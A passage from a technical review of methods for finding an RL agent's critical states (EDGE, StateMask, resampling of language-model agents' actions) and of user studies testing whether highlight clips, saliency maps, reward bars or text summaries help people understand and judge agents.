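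Without forced actions, the method can only find what varies in the recordings. If the robot stops safely at the stairs every time, nothing that happens there helps to predict the reward, so the most dangerous place in the building may get almost no weight.

The weights can still lead people to a real fault in an agent. Guo and colleagues studied a simulated game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. Their runner kept losing to a blocker that deliberately fell to the ground. In a game the runner lost, its most important steps were the ones where the blocker did this. When they hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points.

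To check whether the chosen steps matter, Guo and colleagues designed a fidelity test that does force actions:

1. Take the highest-ranked steps of a recorded run and find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that stretch.
3. Make the agent act at random until the stretch ends.
4. Let the agent finish the game and compare the final reward with the original one.

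If the stretch makes up a fraction $p_l$ of the run and the reward changes by a fraction $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the score is $\ln p_l - \ln p_d$. A lower score is better because it means a short stretch had a large effect. A stretch covering 5% of the run scores -2.3 if the reward changes by 50% of the maximum, and 0 if it changes by 5%. Replaying actions returns the game to the same state only if the game responds the same way each time.

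EDGE had the best fidelity in all three games tested. The comparison covered only other ways of explaining a model that predicts the final reward, so it doesn't show how EDGE would do against measuring importance by the gaps between action values.

### A mask that learns where actions matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the forced random action into the score itself. They train a second network, the mask, which sees each state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual. If it outputs 1, the program replaces the agent's action with a different one chosen at random. Training rewards the mask for replacing many actions while keeping the agent's expected total reward $\eta$ close to its original level:

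$$\min \left|\eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\text{original agent})\right|.$$

The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action unchanged there. Cheng and colleagues' method needs a simulator and access to the agent's choice of action, but not its value estimates or the internals of its network. After training, the mask can score a new state with a single calculation instead of dozens of runs.

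The absolute value in the formula matters for weak agents. If the mask maximised reward, it would replace the agent's action wherever a random one did better, and mark the agent's worst mistakes as unimportant. With the absolute value, an improvement in reward also counts as a change. Cheng and colleagues compared the two versions and found that theirs, with the absolute value, gave more faithful scores for poorly trained agents.

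But the formula compares only totals. If a random action gains seven points in one place and loses seven in another, the total doesn't change, and the mask may label both places unimportant, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The mask also randomises many steps of the same run at once, so its scores can show that the corridor matters as a whole even though no single move there does. This means they may justifiably differ from scores found by forcing single actions.

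Across ten games, the masked agents' average reward differed from the original agents' by a mean of 5% and at most 15%. StateMask scored highest in every game on a version of the fidelity test in which a higher score is better. The test used 500 runs of each agent, and the result held for both the top 10% and the top 40% of ranked steps.

They also used each method in turn to choose 10% of each agent's steps, made the agent act at random on those steps, and measured how far its win rate fell. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

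| Game | State value | Lazy gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| Runner and blocker | 14.8 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 18.6 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

The lazy gap comes from *Lazy-MDPs* (2022), in which Jacq, Ferret and colleagues let an agent leave a step to a default policy and give it a small penalty whenever it takes control. The agent learns to take control only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. Cheng and colleagues computed the lazy gap as the highest action value minus the average action value, so in their comparison it closely resembles the best–mean gap and depends on the agent's own $Q$-values. Their "state value" method ranks states by $V(s)$. They cite HIGHLIGHTS and the work on critical states as its source, but those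 methods use the gaps between action values. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the best–worst gap.

The test also favours StateMask, because the test randomises actions at the chosen steps and StateMask learned its scores by randomising actions. A method that ranked states by their worst action could do badly on this test and still be the best at finding the stairs. The results also depend on the details of the set-up. In the runner and blocker game, randomising the steps EDGE chose lowered the win rate by only 2.6 points, but Guo and colleagues had reported a fall of 35 points when they randomised the 30 steps that EDGE picked most often.

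Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to watch videos of a kicking game with the important steps highlighted by four methods, and to choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. However, most participants already knew something about explainable reinforcement learning, and an explanation that matches people's intuition doesn't necessarily help them understand the agent. A manager who expects trouble only at the stairs would find a clip of the unfamiliar room counterintuitive, even though it would be more useful than a clip of the stairs.

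Later methods mostly make the mask faster to train or apply it more widely. *RICE* (2024) trains it with standard proximal policy optimisation and a bonus for each replaced action, and reports similar fidelity with much faster training. It then restarts the agent's training from the states that the mask marks as important. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the mask to several agents that share what they learn. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts the total reward from video alone, then masks parts of the video to find which states the prediction depends on. Like EDGE, it finds what predicts the reward in the recordings, which may differ from what would change the reward.

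### Resampling a language model's choices

It is easy to return a language model agent to an earlier state, because its state is mostly the text so far. A program can cut the text at any step and have the model continue from there. The program must also undo any changes the agent's tools have made, but some tools, such as a search engine over a fixed set of documents, change nothing.

Shen and colleagues used this to measure the criticality of each step of a web-search agent. At a given state, they drew several actions from the agent's policy, let the agent finish from each one by always choosing the most likely next word, and took the standard deviation of the final reward, which is the third measure in the robot's table. They tested 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks. In over half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, the standard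 deviation was above 0.4. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that would mean between 20% and 80% of the drawn actions led to a correct answer.

States where the agent chose search terms or a page to open mattered more than states where it summarised a page or wrote the answer, and early states mattered more than later ones. In one task, the agent had to name the singer Rosanne Cash's spouse. One version read that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and answered with his name. Another searched once more and found that she had married John Leventhal in 1995. Shen and colleagues identify the choice between answering and searching again as the critical one. A person judging the agent would learn a lot from a clip of that moment.

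The high-impact states also had higher entropy than the low-impact ones ($p = 0.002$). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a randomly drawn high-impact state would have higher entropy than a randomly drawn low-impact one about 71% of the time. Huang and colleagues instead treat low entropy as a sign that a state is critical, because they look for states where the agent has learned to avoid harmful actions, while Shen and colleagues look for states where it still sometimes takes them. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, its entropy there is zero and resampling the action can't change the result, however bad the alternatives are. Neither method works well at the stair edge, where three of the four actions are safe.

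High entropy doesn't guarantee high impact either, as the robot's dead battery shows. Shen and colleagues use entropy to decide where to concentrate training because measuring the outcomes directly takes too much computation. When they chose states at random instead, the trained agent's score on a measure of answer quality fell from 58.4 to 56.2.

Their measure misses confident mistakes, as they acknowledge. When the robot samples its actions at a temperature of 1, the spread in the unfamiliar room is 11.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot makes the mistake of going forward there more often, almost every time, but the spread falls to 0.05, less than in the corridor (0.08).

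### Separating the action from what happens later

Results can also vary for reasons unrelated to the action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Critical-State RL* while training a language model to use tools. In one group of attempts, the model declined to act every time because it lacked the tool it needed. Yet the rewards ranged from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.477, because of what happened afterwards.

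The variance of a result $z$ in state $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z \mid s) = \operatorname{Var}_a\left(\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,a]\right) + \mathbb{E}_a\left[\operatorname{Var}(z \mid s,a)\right].$$

The first part comes from the choice of action and the second from everything that happens later. Shen and colleagues reduce the second part by making the agent finish every run in the most predictable way. Chen and colleagues estimate both parts. They draw $n$ actions, run $m$ continuations of each, and compute

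$$\hat{V}_{\text{act}} = S^2_{\text{between}} - \frac{S^2_{\text{within}}}{m},$$

where $S^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the actions' average results and $S^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among continuations of the same action.

Suppose the robot can take either of two equally good routes to the office, where the occupant is in half the time and a delivery is worth 20 if they are in and 0 if not. With four continuations per action, each average has a variance of 25, so the routes will usually seem to differ. The variance within each action is 100 on average. The correction subtracts a quarter of that, 25, which removes the apparent difference on average. In a single small sample, the estimate can still be wrong or even negative. Running more continuations doesn't make up for trying too few actions, because an important action may never come up.

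Even a large variance from the action isn't enough for Chen and colleagues to call a state critical. Their definition has three conditions:

- The action must affect the final outcome only through a reward that the program can measure soon afterwards.
- Some action must earn more of this reward than a reference policy does on average.
- The actions that the agent tends to choose must differ in their expected reward.

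The second condition is similar to regret, so a state where the agent already does as well as possible doesn't count. The stair edge fails this test if the reference policy is the robot's usual one.

Chen and colleagues tested the definition on tasks in which a function or piece of information the model needs is missing until the next turn of the conversation. For each test case, they sampled eight actions and ran four continuations of each. They then trained one copy of the model on its reply before the missing item arrived and another on its reply afterwards.

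| Missing item | Reply trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | After it arrives | 0.0267 | 14% to 28.3% |
| Function | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14% to 9.5% |
| Information | Before it arrives | 0.0361 | 43.5% to 47.3% |
| Information | After it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% to 44.5% |

In both tasks, training helped more on the reply where the action accounted for more of the variance. But each task had only two replies to choose from, so guessing would have got both right one time in four. The results for the better replies average four training runs, while those for the other replies come from one run each.

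Both groups chose states to train an agent on, and neither tested whether showing those states to people helps. Training gains little from a state where the agent reliably does the right thing, but a manager still needs to see that the robot stops at the stairs. Both methods also sample actions from the agent's own policy, so they can miss the mistakes the agent makes confidently, which viewers most need to see.

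A language model can write anything, so it's impossible to force every possible action, and someone has to suggest alternatives. Chen and colleagues describe a related method for failed runs, Critical Step Optimization. An expert proposes a different action at a suspicious step, and the agent continues from there, which tests whether the change helps. In the unfamiliar room, this would mean suggesting that the robot go left and letting it carry on.

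## What later user studies found

Few user studies have tested clips chosen by outcome-based scores. Most later studies tested clips chosen by the gaps between action values, and most built on the 2018 experiments, where such clips helped people choose the better of two simple Pac-Man agents. Those experiments left open whether the advantage would hold for agents that use neural networks, for other tasks, and for viewers who also get explanations of individual decisions.

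### Important clips, random clips and saliency maps

Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play the Atari version of Pac-Man. One learned from the ordinary score, one received reward only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers recruited 133 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each person one of four kinds of summary, each with five clips of 21 states. For two of the groups, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the clips using the best–second gap. The other two groups saw random clips from the same recordings.

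One group of each pair also saw saliency maps, images that mark the parts of the input the agent relied on. To make a map, the program starts with the value of the chosen action and works back through the network's layers, dividing that value among the pixels. It then colours the most relevant pixels green.

In the first task, participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy in writing and chose, from six objects such as ghosts, power pellets and Pac-Man itself, up to three that they thought mattered most to it. They gained a point for each right object and lost one for each wrong one. In the second task, they compared the agents two at a time and chose which should play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice.

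| Summary | Correct choices of the better agent | Average score for picking objects, all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Important clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without maps, people who saw important clips did better on both tasks than people who saw random clips ($p = 0.014$ for choosing agents and $p = 0.008$ for picking objects). The effect size for choosing agents was 0.30, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw important clips would outscore one who saw random clips about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. People who saw random clips scored 54%, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval 45% to 64%).

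With maps, the advantage of important clips was larger for picking objects (effect size 0.58) but no longer significant for choosing agents ($p = 0.18$).

Even the best groups understood the agents only moderately well. For the agent that learned only from power pellets, the correct objects were power pellets and Pac-Man. If Pac-Man also counted as correct for the other two agents, a viewer who ticked only Pac-Man for each agent would have scored 3, which is higher than any group's average.

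Huber and colleagues made ten different random summaries, so one lucky or unlucky draw could not decide the result. But everyone in the groups with important clips seems to have watched the same clips of each agent, so the evidence, as in 2018, concerns three particular summaries.

The maps made almost no difference to either score when people saw important clips. With random clips, the maps may have helped people choose the better agent ($p = 0.062$), but people who saw them did worse at picking objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved scores, and got $p = 0.965$ for picking objects with random clips. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035, so the maps may well have misled people on that task.

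Viewers mostly ignored the maps. In the first task, fewer than a third of participants' justifications for their answers mentioned the green areas, and the share was even lower in the second. Some people in the pilot studies misread the maps, thinking an agent was good if its attention was spread over the screen, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. Others found the green areas hard to follow in a video.

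The maps may have helped people write their descriptions. Those who saw important clips with maps scored 2.13 on the descriptions, against 1.50 without maps ($p = 0.088$), mainly because they noticed that the agents paid most attention to what was close to Pac-Man.

### Showing the reward in parts

A saliency map shows where an agent is looking but not what it expects to gain. Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward decomposition, in which the agent learns a separate action value for each kind of reward and acts on their sum:

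$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

Viewers see the parts as a bar chart. Suppose the delivery robot kept separate values for deliveries and accidents. At the stair edge, its estimate of -50 for going back might consist of 8 for deliveries and -58 for accidents. In the unfamiliar room, its estimate of 4 for going back might be 4 for deliveries and 0 for accidents. A manager who knew that room would see at once that the robot expected no accident there. The bars can reveal an error in the agent's values that a gap computed from the same values would not, provided that the summary includes the room and shows the bars for every action. The developer also has to train the agent with separate values from the start.

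Septon and colleagues ran one study with a simulated motorway and another with Pac-Man. After excluding people who failed an attention question or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants in the first and 159 in the second. The agents earned different rewards. On the motorway, for example, one agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane, while another earned 8 for the right-hand lane and 1 for speeding up. For each pair of rewards, participants said whether the agent preferred the first, preferred the second or was indifferent, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

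Participants saw either random moments or important ones, which HIGHLIGHTS chose for the motorway and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose for Pac-Man. The moments appeared either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. The table gives the $p$-values for the share of correct answers.

| Comparison | Motorway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Important videos better than random videos | Not significant | 0.002 |
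| Random images with bars better than random videos | 0.014 | Below 0.001 |
| Random images with bars better than important videos | 0.017 | Below 0.001 |
| Important images with bars against random images with bars | Not significant | Not significant |

Most of the benefit came from the bars. People who saw them beside randomly chosen images did better than people who watched videos of important moments, even though still images don't show how a situation developed. Septon and colleagues point out that the bars may have suited the task too well, because they display the quantities that participants had to rank. That made choosing the right moments less important.

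Showing important moments with bars worked best in some of the hard cases. For the motorway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw this combination were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for random moments with bars, 26% for important moments without bars and 18% for random moments without bars. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap. For the Pac-Man agent that preferred eating ghosts to normal pellets, even the best group recognised this preference only 31% of the time, slightly below chance.

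Septon and colleagues suggest that important clips didn't help on the motorway because agents there can't behave in many different ways. Their measure of importance there, the best–worst gap, may be another reason. A crash loses the agent 3 points and ends the run. Suppose an agent can earn 8 points on every step and the discount factor is 0.9, so its future is worth 80 points. An action that causes a crash then loses 83 points, while changing lanes once instead of speeding up loses only 3. A summary built from this gap will consist largely of near-crashes, where agents with quite different preferences all avoid the crash.

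### Videos against written summaries

The 2026 version of *From Actions to Words* compares HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a written summary that contains no clips. Its program converts 50 recorded runs into text describing what the agent observed and did at each step. A language model then generates several summaries of the agent's behaviour from this text, and the program keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

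The study with viewers used a small grid in which an agent must find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see well ahead and succeeded in 93% of runs, another could see only a 3-by-3 area and succeeded in 77%, and a third acted at random and never succeeded. After exclusions, the study had 192 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Prolific.

In the first task, participants watched an agent for two minutes and then judged both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight questions, and 75.5% preferred it overall. In the second task, they saw one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. People who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent ($p = 0.0008$).

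The two kinds of summary may not work equally well, even though the difference between them wasn't significant. The first version of *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gave odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39 for the three agents. The first two favoured one kind of summary and the third favoured the other, and with fewer than 200 people the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either.

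Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. But the language model received only descriptions of what happened, not the agent's values or network, so any reason it gave was an interpretation. Experts scored the points in the summaries at 84% of the maximum for correctness. They all rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path.

Written summaries have the advantage that errors in the agent's value estimates can't affect them directly. But the program looks for recurring patterns, so its summary of the delivery robot would probably describe the corridor and leave out the unfamiliar room, which accounts for four steps in 1,000.

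People can also understand one kind of summary better without strongly preferring it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people saw two kinds of summary of how several agents divide up a job. They answered questions about coordination better with the new kind but showed little preference for it, even though they learned their accuracy before rating the summaries.

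### One selection rule against another

Most of these studies compare clips chosen by one measure of importance with random clips, so a developer can't use them to choose between measures. Amitai and Amir came closest to comparing two rules directly. They tested HIGHLIGHTS against their own program, which shows moments where two agents would choose differently, by asking people to pick the better agent.

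In Frogger, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the better agent, and some explained that one agent looked indecisive. People who saw the disagreements did much better. The motorway results were mixed. People who saw the disagreements did significantly better in one comparison ($p = 0.014$), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another comparison, they did worse on one of the questions. Amitai and Amir conclude that showing disagreements is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS. More people found the disagreement summaries helpful and free of irrelevant detail, though people found the HIGHLIGHTS summaries more pleasing to watch.

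This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because seeing both agents act from the same starting point may have helped viewers regardless of which rule picked the moments.

Cheng and colleagues compared four scores in their study of StateMask, but they asked people which explanation best matched their intuition. No user study seems to have compared the best–worst gap with the best–second gap, or either gap with policy entropy.

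If one rule led to 70% correct choices and another to 65%, a study would need about 1,370 answers for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three independent answers from each person, that is about 460 people per rule. Huber and colleagues found a larger difference between important and random clips (70% against 54%), which would take only about 50 people per rule to detect.

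Viewers can also choose the moments themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people describe the clip they want by setting conditions on its start, its end and what happens in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts behind another car in lane 1 and finishes in lane 4. A program then searches a library of recordings for matches, without using the agent's values.

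People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with HIGHLIGHTS, but the two groups had only eight and five members. The system also depends on the viewer knowing what to ask. The robot's manager could easily request every clip that ends in the unfamiliar room, but would think to do so only if they already suspected a problem there.

### What each task measures

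These studies use "understanding the agent" to mean several different abilities, and each needs something different from the clips.

| Task | What the clips need to show | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better agent | A difference between the agents that affects their results | Important clips beat random ones in Pac-Man |
| Ranking an agent's preferences | A choice in which the agent gives up one reward for another | Reward bars beat both kinds of clip |
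| Predicting the next action | Examples from which the viewer can generalise correctly | The best examples depend on the task and on how people reason |
| Deciding when to take over | Situations in which the viewer would do better than the agent | Critical states helped people tell two driving policies apart, but made them readier to trust both |
| Matching a summary to an agent | Any habit that the viewer can recognise | Text and videos did about equally well |

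A viewer can be good at predicting what an agent will do but poor at judging how well it works, or the reverse. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that the robot turns left both at the junction and in the unfamiliar room. In every 1,000 steps, the first mistake leads to 100 wrong predictions and the second to only four. But turning left at the junction is worth just 0.1 points less than what the robot does, so the first mistake would make the manager misjudge the robot's results by only 10 points over those steps. In the unfamiliar room, the difference is 7 points per visit, or 28 in total. A summary that corrected the first mistake would do far better in a test of prediction, but one that corrected the second would do better in a test of judging how well the robot works.

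Even the way researchers pick test questions can determine which summary scores best. If they draw the questions from the robot's ordinary day, 80% will be about the corridor, compared with one in six if they draw them evenly from the six states.

A clip of the stair edge doesn't help anyone rank the robot's preferences, because the robot has a reason not to fall whatever its goal is. It also doesn't help the manager decide when to take over, because the robot handles the stairs well.

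In a single experiment, adding saliency maps to random clips seemed to help people choose the better agent but make it harder for them to pick out the important objects. Neither difference is strong evidence by itself, but together they are a good reason not to assume that an aid that helps with one task will help with another.

### Few games and clearly different agents

Nearly all the evidence comes from Pac-Man, Frogger, a simulated motorway and small gridworlds. These are easy to explain to volunteers, and a five-second clip shows most of what is going on. A clip of an agent managing a power grid would probably need much more explanation, and it is unclear whether viewers would learn as much from it.

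Researchers also usually build the agents to behave differently. Huber and colleagues changed the rewards to produce distinct styles of play, as did Septon and colleagues, and one of the three agents in *From Actions to Words* acted at random. In practice, a person may have to choose between two versions of one system that differ only in a few rare situations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) comes closer to this problem. Its participants gave feedback to an agent and then judged its updated policy, but the six policies were still trained on deliberately different preferences.

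Most participants were crowd workers who had just learned the rules from a short tutorial, and some paid little attention. Septon and colleagues excluded 37 of the 164 people in their motorway study, though only five in the Pac-Man study. Engineers may also react differently to the same material. In Huber and colleagues' study, 17 people with advanced experience of AI completed the comparison of agents. Those who saw maps got more of the three choices right (2.5 on average when the maps came with important clips) than those who saw important clips alone (1.6). With four or five people in each group, this could easily be chance, but it gives developers some reason to doubt that all viewers ignore the maps.
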